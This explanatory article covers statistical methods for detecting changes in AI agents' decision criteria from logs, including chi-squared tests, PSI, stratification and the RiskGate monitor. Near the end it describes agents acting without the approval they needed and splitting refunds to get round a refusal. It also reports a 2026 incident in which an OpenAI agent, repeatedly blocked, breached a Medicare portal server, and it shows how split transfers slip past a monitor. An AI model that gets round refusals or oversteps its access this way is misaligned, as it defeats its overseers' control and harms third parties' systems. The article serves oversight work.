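# Detecting changes in an AI system's decision criteria from its decision history

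## What a decision history shows that one output does not

Many organisations now let AI systems make routine decisions, such as whether to approve a payment, which software tool to call, or when to stop and ask a person for permission. These systems are often agents, meaning language models that can act through other software. Each decision is logged, and a decision history is the time-ordered record of the cases a system faced, the options it had and the actions it chose. Analysts use it to find out whether the system has started to weigh cases differently, when the change began, and how it weighs them now. Most of their methods are older than the systems and come largely from industrial quality control and the economics of choice.

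The usual alternative is to read decisions one at a time and judge whether each is acceptable under the rules. This catches plain errors, but it is a poor way to detect that a system has become slightly stricter or more lenient.

### A refund agent

In a fictional example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. In the spring, the agent approves 60% of requests, escalates 30% to a human colleague and denies 10%. In the autumn, it approves 57%, escalates 30% and denies 13%. A reviewer reads the autumn decisions and finds every one defensible.

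The reviewer may well be right about the one decision even if the agent has changed. Refund rules settle the easy cases, such as a kettle that arrived broken or a coat returned after two years of wear. Other requests could reasonably be decided either way. For example, a regular customer might return a lamp on day 33 to a shop that promises refunds for 30 days and allows discretion afterwards. If the agent used to approve most requests of that kind and now denies most of them, no single denial is a mistake. The change is in the proportion of requests it denies, which a reviewer can't see from one decision.

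Human judgment has a parallel in what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "noise", the unwanted variability between people who judge the same case. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he told Evan Nesterak that noise is "something you cannot identify in any particular judgment". To measure it, he recommended a "noise audit", which involves giving one realistic case to many people who do the same job, such as insurance underwriters, and looking at the spread of their answers. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Similarly, an analyst can establish that an agent treats day-33 lamps differently from before without settling how anyone ought to treat them.

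Real shifts can be far larger than three points. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports on language models that review scientific papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers went from accept to reject and none went the other way. The sample was only 24 papers, but chance is unlikely to explain such a one-sided change. Someone who read only one of the rejections would probably have taken it for an ordinary harsh review.

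### Cases, options, policies and criteria

A case, written x, is what the system is given to decide on, which here is a request with the order and the customer's account. The options are the actions the system can take in that case. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard arrangement for systems that choose news articles or responses to support queries. A case arrives, the system picks an action from a set that may depend on the case, and a result follows.

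The policy, π(a|x), is the probability that the system takes action a in case x. If the agent would approve seven out of ten requests exactly like the lamp request, then π(approve|lamp) = 0.7.

The decision criterion is the rule, threshold or set of weights by which the system ranks its options. A simple version adds up the features of a request:

s(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

Each f is a feature, such as days since purchase or proof of payment, and each w is that feature's weight. The agent approves when the score s(x) reaches an upper threshold, denies when it falls below a lower one, and escalates in between.

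Suppose both thresholds rise a little. In the spring, the agent approved the strongest 60% of requests, escalated the next 30% and denied the rest. In the autumn, it approves the strongest 57%, escalates the next 30% and denies the rest. Requests between the 57% and 60% marks have moved from approval to escalation, and requests between the 87% and 90% marks have moved from escalation to denial. The decision has changed for 6% of requests, although the approval and denial totals have each shifted by only three points and no request has gone straight from approval to denial. Every affected request is close to a threshold, where a reviewer has the least reason to object.

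A change in the weights can be harder to see. The agent might give less weight to receipts and more to how much a customer has spent, and still approve 60% of requests, though different ones. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) describe a hypothetical banking agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons shift, so a test on the approval rate misses the change.

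Policy and criterion are separate ideas because most systems act with some randomness. A common way to connect them, which the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls SoftMax, gives each option its own score s(a,x) and sets

π(a|x) = exp(β·s(a,x)) / Σ_b exp(β·s(b,x))

where the sum runs over all the options b. The number β fixes how reliably the best-scoring option wins. At β = 0 every option is equally likely; at a high β the system nearly always takes the top one. The scores express the criterion, and the policy is what comes out once the randomness is in.

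### What a usable record holds

An analyst who wants to reason back from actions to criteria needs more than a list of actions.

| Field | In the refund example | The difficulty if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The case | Request, order, price, account history | A stricter agent looks the same as weaker requests |
| The options open | Approve, escalate, deny, perhaps store credit | A denial may have been the only choice left |
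| The permissions in force | The agent may refund up to €200 alone | A lower limit looks like caution |
| The action | The agent's own choice, before any correction | Staff corrections pass for the agent's choices |
| The outcome | Paid, withdrawn, reversed on appeal | Nobody can tell whether a change did harm |
| The time | Date and hour of the decision | Nobody can date a change |
| The versions of model, prompt and tools | Identifiers for each | Nobody can match a change to an update |

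Actual logs often omit the options that were available to the system. *Brain API* (2026) compares its own record format with the log of an ordinary admission checker, a program that receives one proposed action and allows or blocks it. From the checker's log, an auditor could answer only two of six questions about a decision, and could not learn whether a compliant alternative had been available. The new format allowed the auditor to answer all six, but this result is less impressive because the format's designers also chose the questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log the plans an agent rejected.

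Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer record the permissions behind an action or the reasoning that led to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists fields that would help document permissions: the scope and duration of the agent's authority, the rule that the policy check matched, and the approval status. It also warns that a log this complete is an attractive target for thieves because it is full of personal data and access credentials.

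Even the recorded action can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues describe how editors at the news site MSN sometimes locked an article in place, overriding the learning system's choice. They note that typical systems record only the override, so an analyst reading such a log would be studying the editors' choices in those cases, not the system's.

Recording the version takes particular care when a provider hosts the model, because the model can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore logs both the model name that the researcher requested and the one that the provider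 reported. Logging both names may still miss a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a model with a fixed version identifier in June and again in August. By August, one component of the model's bias had halved, another was exactly the same, and the model refused two questions it had previously answered. The record should therefore include the date as well as the version.

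Replaying a decision later requires more information. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) adds the sampling settings, which control the model's randomness, and enough detail about the surrounding software to recreate the conditions in which the model made the decision.

How well commercial toolkits meet these demands is uncertain. Solozobov's *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) checked example logs from six of them against seven properties and rated the logs between 42.9% and 85.7% complete, with a gap in the reasoning behind decisions in all six. These figures are preliminary, because one person classified a single demonstration log from each toolkit. The logging articles of the EU's AI Act require automatic logs from high-risk systems, kept for at least six months, but Solozobov's *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time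 Risk Systems* (2026) notes that they prescribe no data model. An operator who keeps logs for only six months may also delete the baseline period, the stretch of history that serves as normal, before anyone suspects a change.

### Four ways a history can change

The fields matter because four different things can alter a history: the caseload (the mix of cases that arrive), the options and permissions, the criterion (together with how consistently the system applies it), and the way the log records actions. One equation holds them all. Let pₜ(x) be the share of case x in the caseload of period t, and let Rₜ(c|a) be the probability that the log files action a under category c. Then category c takes up this share of the log:

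Pₜ(c) = Σₓ pₜ(x) Σₐ πₜ(a|x) Rₜ(c|a)

The policy πₜ in turn depends on the available options and the criterion. The totals show an analyst only the left-hand side of the equation, and a change in any of the four factors could explain the difference between the refund agent's spring and autumn figures.

Higher thresholds would produce this change, as above, but so would a different mix of requests. Suppose half the spring requests concern damaged goods, of which the agent approves 70% and escalates 30%. The other half come from customers who changed their minds, of which it approves 50%, escalates 30% and denies 20%. Overall, it approves 60%, escalates 30% and denies 10%. If damaged goods fall to 35% of requests, the agent approves exactly 57%, escalates 30% and denies 13% without any change in policy.

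The same autumn figures could appear if the shop withdrew the agent's power to offer store credit, which the log had counted as approval, and the agent then denied the 3% of requests for which the rules allowed only store credit. They could also appear without any change in what the agent does, if 3% of customers abandon an approved request before the money goes out and an update to the ticketing software starts to file those requests as denials.

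Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news shift the interests of MSN's readers as a group, and saw changes over time in the business rules that processed their system's output. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) drew on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

### Two questions to keep apart

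Has behaviour changed? Has the criterion changed? It is easy to answer the first and believe one has answered the second.

In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2025) built 99 agents, each imitating one member of the US Congress. All ran on the same small language model, and each drew on a database of its politician's tweets. The researchers asked the agents the same questions at 14 points between 2018 and 2024, allowing them only the tweets written up to that date. Answers about public health shifted most around the onset of COVID-19, while answers about candy and chocolate, which served as a control, showed no such pattern. The test detected a change in behaviour even though the model stayed the same and only the material it read before answering had changed. Someone who saw only the answers could not have known whether the tweets or the model had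 changed.

Two different criteria can also lead to the same recorded actions, which limits what any amount of behavioural data can establish about a system's internal procedure.

The word "drift" is somewhat confusing here because authors use it for change on two timescales. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, it means change over months, between versions or dates. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), it means change within a single task. For example, an agent told to maximise profits in a simulated stock market gradually stops pursuing that goal, or does so after being given a weaker agent's transcript. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines this second kind by its onset, the step after which the agent's actions no longer match any faithful way of doing the task. An agent can drift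 this way within every long task even if its policy stays the same over months.

Machine learning uses "drift" in two further senses. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) explains that "data drift" is a change in the inputs and "concept drift" is a change in how inputs relate to the desired outputs. For the refund agent, data drift is a change in the caseload, and concept drift happens if the shop rewrites its refund rules. The agent's own criterion may not have changed when the rules did, and the problem could be that it should have.

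### Four statistical terms

A model's decisions vary somewhat even when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites measurements in which the same version of a model gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. An analyst therefore has to ask how much difference chance alone would produce.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing has changed, for instance that the refund agent's action probabilities are the same in both seasons. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

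Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. It grows with the number of decisions, so if a test finds no change in a short history, that is weak evidence that the agent stayed the same.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

This measure is zero when P and Q are identical, and it generally changes if they swap places. *Agent Drift* (2026) applies it to the parameter values that agents pass to their tools in different periods. For the refund agent, with autumn as P, spring as Q and natural logarithms, it is about 0.005. That is small, but it measures only the size of the shift. Whether chance could explain the shift depends on how many requests the percentages are based on.

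## Comparing the actions chosen in two periods

If the refund agent made 1,000 decisions in each season, its approvals fell from 600 in the spring to 570 in the autumn, and its denials rose from 100 to 130.

### The chi-squared test

The chi-squared test compares the actual counts with those expected if the agent's action probabilities had stayed the same. Pooling the two seasons gives the best estimate of those probabilities. The 2,000 decisions include 1,170 approvals, 600 escalations and 230 denials, so an unchanged agent would have produced about half of each total in each season.

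| | Approve | Escalate | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Autumn | 570 | 300 | 130 |
| Expected in each season | 585 | 300 | 115 |

The statistic adds up the squared gaps over all six cells, dividing each by its expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Approvals contribute 2 × 15²/585 ≈ 0.8, escalations contribute 0, and denials contribute 2 × 15²/115 ≈ 3.9, for a total of about 4.7. Denials make up most of the total because a gap of 15 is more surprising in a category of 115 than in one of 585.

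If nothing has changed, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. With two periods, the degrees of freedom equal the number of categories minus one, which here is two. A value of 4.7 or more has a probability of about 0.10. Analysts usually want a p-value below 0.05, which requires a statistic above 5.99. The shop therefore can't rule out chance.

With 3,000 decisions in each season and the same percentages, every term triples, so the statistic is about 14 and p is about 0.001. The agent's behavior is the same in both versions of the example, so p is lower only because there is more evidence.

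With 1,000 decisions per season, the test would miss a real change of this size slightly more than half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the shop would need about 2,060 decisions per season.

### The population stability index

Lenders have a similar problem with their applicants. A bank that scores loan applications with a statistical model wants to know whether this year's applicants still resemble the people whose data went into the model. The customary measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of each category then and now. It can equally be used for actions:

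PSI = Σₐ (P(a) − Q(a)) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Here P is the autumn distribution and Q is the spring one. The PSI is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from autumn to spring and from spring to autumn, so swapping the seasons doesn't change its value. For the refund agent, approvals contribute 0.0015 and denials 0.0079, for a total of about 0.009.

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants a closer look, and a higher value may mean the model needs to be rebuilt. The refund agent's PSI is well below 0.1. If escalations stayed at 30%, denials would have to rise from 10% to about 21% for the PSI to reach 0.1.

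These levels have little justification. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 work by Lewis and call them arbitrary because they do not account for sample size. In simulations with ten equally common categories and no change, 24% of samples of 50 cases gave a value above 0.25.

Large samples have the opposite problem, because the PSI can stay below 0.1 despite a real change. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, simulated unchanged populations a million times at each of several sample sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the PSI never reached 0.1. In one of their examples of a real change, ten risk groups each start with 10% of customers, then one falls to 5% and another grows to 15%. The PSI is 0.055, also below 0.1, whether the bank has a thousand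 customers or a million.

The result also depends on how the analyst draws the categories. Du Pisanie and Visagie describe ten groups whose shares alternate between 5% and 15%, which gives a PSI of 0.275 against a baseline of 10% per group. If neighbouring groups are merged, all five resulting groups have a 20% share in both distributions, and the PSI drops to zero. If the shop logs both full and partial refunds as "approve", no statistic computed from the log can detect that the agent now prefers partial ones.

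A new action makes the PSI infinite. If the agent never offered store credit in the spring but did in the autumn, the formula divides by zero. Software often avoids this by replacing the zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. If store credit makes up 1% of autumn decisions, it adds about 0.09 to the PSI when the zero is replaced with one in a million, and about 0.05 when it is replaced with one in ten thousand. Listing new actions separately is better.

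The PSI can serve as a significance test once it takes the sample sizes into account. With n decisions in one period and m in the other, the quantity

nm/(n+m) × PSI

approximately follows the same chi-squared distribution as before. For 1,000 decisions per season this is 500 × 0.0094 ≈ 4.7, almost exactly the earlier result. According to *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026), the approximation is dependable from about 400 cases in each sample. For smaller samples, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give a procedure that replaces it with simulation. The analyst draws many random samples from the baseline proportions, calculates the PSI for each, and takes as the alarm level the value that only 5% of them exceed.

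*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) describes an easy mistake, which is to multiply the PSI by m alone. Textbooks often give this formula, but it is correct only if the baseline proportions are known exactly. The spring figures come from a sample, so they have sampling error too. For the refund agent, the wrong formula gives 9.4 instead of 4.7, and a p-value of 0.009 instead of 0.10. In the paper's simulations with five categories and equal sample sizes, the mistake raised the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

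Narayanan and Nagaraj ran into a related problem when they monitored the reasoning of simulated agents. They first set the alarm threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline data, and about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier triggered a warning. These false warnings disappeared when they calibrated the threshold using the same sample sizes as the live test.

### Detectable and important changes

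With 3,000 decisions per season, the chi-squared test detects the refund agent's change but the PSI rule does not, because the two measure different things.

| Measure | 1,000 decisions per season | 3,000 decisions per season | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test | 4.7 (p ≈ 0.10) | 14 (p ≈ 0.001) | Judging whether chance could explain the difference |
| PSI | 0.009 | 0.009 | Measuring how far apart the two distributions are |
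| Rise in denials, with 95% confidence interval | 3 points (0.2 to 5.8) | 3 points (1.4 to 4.6) | Estimating how large the real change may be |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, would capture the true value 95% of the time. It is usually the most useful of the three for an operator because a manager can interpret its units directly. For example, a rise of three percentage points means 90 more denied customers in every 3,000.

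A change is detectable if the history is long enough to distinguish it from chance, and important if its consequences call for action. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. In a sample of 100,000, this change has a p-value of 0.15%, but hardly anyone would rebuild a model because of it. A change can also be important but have little effect on the PSI. If the share of cases in which an agent sends a refund to the wrong account rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, this adds only about 0.002 to the index.

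Some monitoring rules consider both the size of a change and its statistical significance. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for finding anomalies in shipping data, treats an input as changed if its PSI is at least 0.25, or if the PSI is at least 0.1 and a significance test gives p below 0.05. This prevents alarms about trivial changes in large samples. But an operator who used the same rule for the refund agent would never get an alarm about the extra denials, however many decisions accumulated.

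Potgieter and colleagues replace the usual null hypothesis, that no category's share has changed, with the hypothesis that no share has changed by more than a chosen tolerance, δ. Their method treats the spring proportions as exact. With the 3,000 autumn decisions, the test gives an alarm if the shop tolerates a change of one percentage point in any category, but not if it tolerates three.

This seems the right way to set up the problem, but their advice on choosing δ partly defeats its purpose. They recommend a multiple of the sampling error, which keeps the test's approximation accurate but makes the tolerance shrink as the history grows. In their example with 10,000 cases in 20 equal groups, it is about 15 cases per group, or 0.15 percentage points. This tolerance still reflects what is detectable. An operator who cares about consequences should set δ from the harm a change would do, and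 check by simulation that the test remains accurate.

### Many categories and repeated decisions

In the table above, the confidence interval for the rise in denials with 1,000 decisions per season excludes zero, even though the chi-squared test found no significant difference. Testing denials alone gives p ≈ 0.035, so an analyst who noticed the rise in the figures and then tested only denials would report a change.

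The analyst would also have tested approvals or escalations if those had looked unusual, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an agent uses 20 tools and an analyst tests each one at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the tests are independent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With three actions, each p-value must be below 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, and the p-value for denials is not. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first one that is not below its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests depend on one another. Alternatively, an analyst can start with a single chi-squared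 test on all the categories and look for which ones changed only if that test is significant. Repeating a test every week also makes a false alarm more likely, and continuous monitoring has its own methods for controlling this.

Repeated decisions within a session also cause false alarms. The chi-squared test counts each decision as separate evidence. But when a customer returns five items in one conversation, the agent may treat the last four like the first because its first answer is still in view. Five such decisions carry less information than five from different customers.

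If each session contains k decisions and the correlation between decisions in the same session is ρ, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Suppose there are five decisions per session and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is then 2.2, so 3,000 decisions carry about as much information as 1,360 independent ones. Dividing the chi-squared statistic of 14 by 2.2 gives 6.4, which raises the p-value from 0.001 to about 0.04. If the agent always repeated its first answer within a session, ρ would be 1, the 3,000 decisions would carry only as much information as 600 independent ones, and the p-value would be about 0.25.

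When sessions differ in length, a permutation test is safer. The analyst keeps each session whole, shuffles the "spring" and "autumn" labels among the sessions, and recalculates the statistic. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the statistic was at least as large as the observed value. The analyst could instead keep one randomly chosen decision from each session, which discards data but is easy to explain. Both methods require a session identifier in the log. If sessions share a customer or a busy weekend, the analyst should shuffle the labels among those larger groups instead.

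### When the caseload moves

A very small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two periods, but it doesn't rule out a change in the mix of requests. As with the fall in damaged goods, such a change can shift the totals even if the agent treats each kind of request as it always has.

A simpler example has only two kinds of case, easy and hard, and counts only whether the agent approves. In both periods, the agent approves 80% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. If 60% of cases are easy in the first period, the total approval rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. If 40% are easy in the second, the rate is 50%. With 1,000 decisions in each period, the chi-squared statistic is about 20 and p is below 0.00001, even though the agent's criterion hasn't changed.

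The overall approval rate can also stay the same when the agent's criteria have changed. Suppose 60% of cases are still easy, but the agent now approves 75% of easy cases and 37.5% of hard ones. The overall rate is 45% + 15% = 60%, the same as before. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn of the same problem in lending, where two shifts among a bank's customers can offset each other and leave the average risk unchanged.

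A sensible first step is to apply the chi-squared test and the PSI to the cases instead of the actions. The drop from 60% to 40% easy cases gives a PSI of 0.16, which is high enough to justify a closer look even by the customary thresholds. If the mix of cases has changed, the analyst needs to separate the effect of that change from the effect of any change in the agent.

Stratification means sorting the cases into groups and comparing the periods within each group. If only the mix of cases has changed, the approval rates stay at 80% for easy cases and 30% for hard ones, and the apparent change disappears. Stratification also reveals a change in the agent that leaves the total number of approvals the same. For example, with 600 easy and 400 hard cases in each period, approvals fall from 480 to 450 among the easy cases and rise from 120 to 150 among the hard ones. The chi-squared statistics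 for the two groups are 4.3 and 5.0, which sum to 9.3 with two degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.009.

The analyst should define the strata by features logged before the agent acted. If the agent labels cases "easy" or "hard", a change in its judgment could change the labels without changing the approval rate within each label. Very fine strata are also a problem, because each one contains too few decisions to show a change.

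Reweighting produces one adjusted figure instead of several. The analyst chooses a standard caseload, in which stratum g has the share w_g, and applies the agent's actual approval rate in each stratum to it:

adjusted rate = Σ_g w_g · (approval rate in stratum g)

This is the same as weighting each decision. If 40% of a period's cases are easy and the standard is 60%, each easy case counts as 1.5 cases and each hard case as two-thirds of a case. The adjusted approval rate is 60%, the same as in the earlier period. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, so 1,000 weighted decisions give about as much precision as 860 unweighted ones. If a kind of case appears in only one of the periods, weighting can't make up for its absence, and the comparison has to leave those cases out.

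The choice of standard caseload can decide the conclusion. Here is the agent that moved from 80% and 30% to 75% and 37.5%:

| Easy cases in the standard caseload | Adjusted approval rate before | Adjusted approval rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 67.5% |

The same agent has become more lenient, stayed the same or become stricter, depending on the row. An analyst should therefore choose the standard before looking at the results and publish the rates for each stratum alongside the adjusted total.

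The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is for small changes that run in the same direction across strata. Suppose approvals fall from 80% to 76% among 600 easy cases per period, and from 30% to 26% among 400 hard ones. Neither fall is significant alone, with p-values of about 0.09 and 0.21. The test pools them. For each stratum g, it takes the later period's approvals, A_g, and subtracts the number expected if the two periods had the same approval rate, E_g. It then adds up these gaps, squares the total and divides by the total variance:

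CMH = (Σ_g (A_g − E_g))² / Σ_g V_g

V_g = n₁n₂m₁m₂ / (N²(N − 1))

Within each stratum, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two periods, m₁ and m₂ are the numbers approved and not approved, and N is the total. The later period has 12 fewer approvals than expected among easy cases and 8 fewer among hard ones, a total difference of −20. The variances are about 51.5 for easy cases and 40.4 for hard ones. The test statistic is therefore (−20)²/(51.5 + 40.4) ≈ 4.4 with one degree of freedom, which gives p ≈ 0.04. A chi-squared test that combines easy and hard cases gives p ≈ 0.07.

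The test adds the gaps before squaring them, so opposite changes cancel. For the agent that moved to 75% and 37.5%, the gaps are −15 and +15, and the statistic is zero. A non-significant Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel result is therefore evidence against a general move towards strictness or leniency, but not against every change of criterion. Analysts should also run the separate tests within strata.

### Features that the log leaves out

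All three adjustments work only if the log records the features that affect the agent's decisions. Suppose half of the hard cases come with a photograph of the damage, which the agent sees but the log doesn't record. The agent approves 50% of hard cases with a photograph and 10% of those without, for an average of 30%. If the proportion with photographs falls to a quarter, the average drops to 20%. The agent would then look stricter under stratification, reweighting and the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, although its criterion is the same. More data would make this wrong conclusion look more certain. A shift in an unrecorded feature can also hide a real change in the criterion, if their effects offset each other.

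The operator can calculate how large a hidden shift in the caseload would have to be to explain the drop in the approval rate. If the agent's criteria haven't changed, the drop equals the gap in approval rates between the two kinds of case multiplied by the change in their shares. With a gap of 40 points, a ten-point drop requires the share with photographs to fall by 25 points. The shop's staff may know whether it fell that much. A two-point drop would require a fall of only five points, which would be hard to rule out. To remove the problem altogether, the operator has to record which cases have photographs, or give the agent fixed test cases so that the caseload can't vary.

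The meaning of a recorded feature can also change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new company enters the market and checks everyone's credit for its own advertising, every customer gains an enquiry without becoming riskier. For the refund agent, this could happen if the shop started counting "days since purchase" from delivery instead of payment. Requests would then move between strata even though neither the requests nor the agent had really changed.

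### RiskGate

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a system called RiskGate that applies several of these ideas while an agent is working. It checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks the action if the agent's recent behaviour has moved too far from the baseline. It monitors the distributions of transaction outcomes and tool calls separately.

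The first step is to estimate the baseline. RiskGate uses a Dirichlet estimate, which adds a small number of imaginary observations to every category before calculating the shares:

baseline share of tool k = (n_k + α_k) / (N + Σⱼ αⱼ)

Here n_k is the number of calls to tool k, α_k is the number of imaginary calls added to that count, and N is the total number of real calls. In the paper's example, an agent has made 70 balance checks, 20 transfers and 10 changes to account settings. With one imaginary call added for each tool, the shares are 68.9%, 20.4% and 10.7%. The adjustment is small, but it gives an unused tool a share above zero, so the first call to it doesn't produce an infinite divergence.

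RiskGate keeps a separate baseline for each customer tier and blends it with the overall baseline. For tool calls, the baseline of a tier with N past observations has a weight of N/(N + 300). With 100 observations, the tier's own baseline gets a quarter of the weight and the overall baseline gets the rest. This is a limited form of stratification. If the mix of cases changes within a tier, RiskGate may still raise an alarm even though the agent's criterion hasn't changed.

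The system then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the baseline and the agent's latest 200 tool calls, and does the same for its latest 300 transaction outcomes. It sets each alarm level by simulating 5,000 windows of the same size from the baseline and taking the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed. The 0.5% is a Bonferroni correction for testing two distributions, which limits the combined false-alarm rate to 1% per check.

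A window of 300 decisions is too short to reliably detect a change as small as the refund agent's. With three actions, the alarm level would be about 0.025 bits, while the divergence between spring and autumn is about 0.007 bits. Even with the divergence that chance adds, only about 9% of autumn windows would cross the alarm level. RiskGate is better suited to sudden, large changes.

The calibration simulation treats the baseline as exact and the decisions as independent, so a short baseline or a run of similar requests would raise the false alarm rate above the stated rate. Marín and Chaudhary offer an optional correction for dependence, which replaces the number of decisions, n, with n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between one decision and the next. However, they apply it only to a separate test for unequal treatment of customer groups.

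RiskGate can also adjust its alarm levels through trial and error. The scoring for this penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, although Marín and Chaudhary write that the system should err towards false alarms rather than misses.

There is no measured evidence yet that RiskGate works. Marín and Chaudhary report no detection or false-alarm rates and leave an empirical evaluation for later. They offer two worked examples with assumed numbers. In the first, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 each to stay below a $5,000 approval limit. After four transfers, the divergence in tool use is 0.002 bits, below the alarm level of 0.085. The tool-use monitor therefore misses the attack, and a separate rule about sequences of transfers stops the fifth transfer.

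In the second example, a credit agent gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. Marín and Chaudhary calculate that RiskGate would intervene 108 applications before the p-value of an ordinary significance test fell below 0.05. However, their rule for an alert from that test also requires a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap at that stage is under 11 points, so the test would not have triggered an alert.

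The RiskGate paper also compares RiskGate with eleven failures that other researchers documented in live agents. By the paper's own assessment, coverage is high for two, partial for eight and low for one. The paper also cites as support that *Agent Drift* independently chose Kullback–Leibler divergence to monitor tool use, but this agreement is weak evidence that the measure catches real changes at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

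## Counting actions by whether they were authorized

RiskGate's tool-use monitor missed the series of $4,800 transfers because transfers are a normal part of that agent's work. They were suspicious only because each was just under the $5,000 approval limit. An analyst can look for such behaviour directly by sorting actions into authorization categories, which record whether the agent had permission to take them.

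### A coding scheme

Five categories cover most situations. The refund agent, which may refund up to €200 on its own, could produce all of them.

| Authorization category | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted outright | The agent refunds €150 for a broken kettle |
| Approval needed and sought | The agent asks a colleague, who agrees, and then refunds €350 |
| Approval needed and not sought | The agent refunds €350 without asking |
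| Refused and then attempted by another route | A colleague refuses the €350, and the agent issues two refunds of €175 |
| Outside the task | The agent changes the delivery address on a different order |

The agent uses the same refund tool in every row except the last, so a count of tool calls can't separate these rows.

Some actions fit more than one category, so the coders (the people or programs that assign the categories) need a fixed order of questions. They can ask whether the action served the task, then whether someone had already refused what the agent was trying to get, then whether the rules required approval, and finally whether the agent asked for it. An agent has sought approval only if it asks and waits for the answer before acting, and this includes cases where it is refused and stops. Coders should include failed attempts, because the aim is to learn what the agent chooses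 to do.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds in each of two months, of which 200 are above the limit. In the first month it asks about 190 of these, and in the second about 170. The tools, the amounts and the number of refunds are the same, but the agent now goes ahead without asking 30 times instead of 10. This could mean that it gives permission less weight relative to finishing the task. With the SoftMax rule and only two options, the trade-off looks like this:

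ln( π(ask|x) / π(go ahead|x) ) = β(w_P − w_T·d)

Here w_P is the weight on having permission, w_T is the weight on completing the task, and d is how much progress the agent loses by waiting for an answer. If the agent goes from asking 95% of the time to asking 85% of the time, the left-hand side falls from about 2.9 to about 1.7. A lower w_P or a higher w_T would explain the fall. But if colleagues have become slower to reply, d has risen and both weights may be unchanged. The analyst can check whether replies have slowed from the times of the requests and replies.

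### The Medicare portal incident

A real example of a refusal followed by another attempt occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent tried to get figures from a government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model, to research public spending on medicines, as part of what TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) describes as a capability evaluation. In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese says that the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information, and reached both public and non-public files.

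Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). In an email quoted in the article, OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information.

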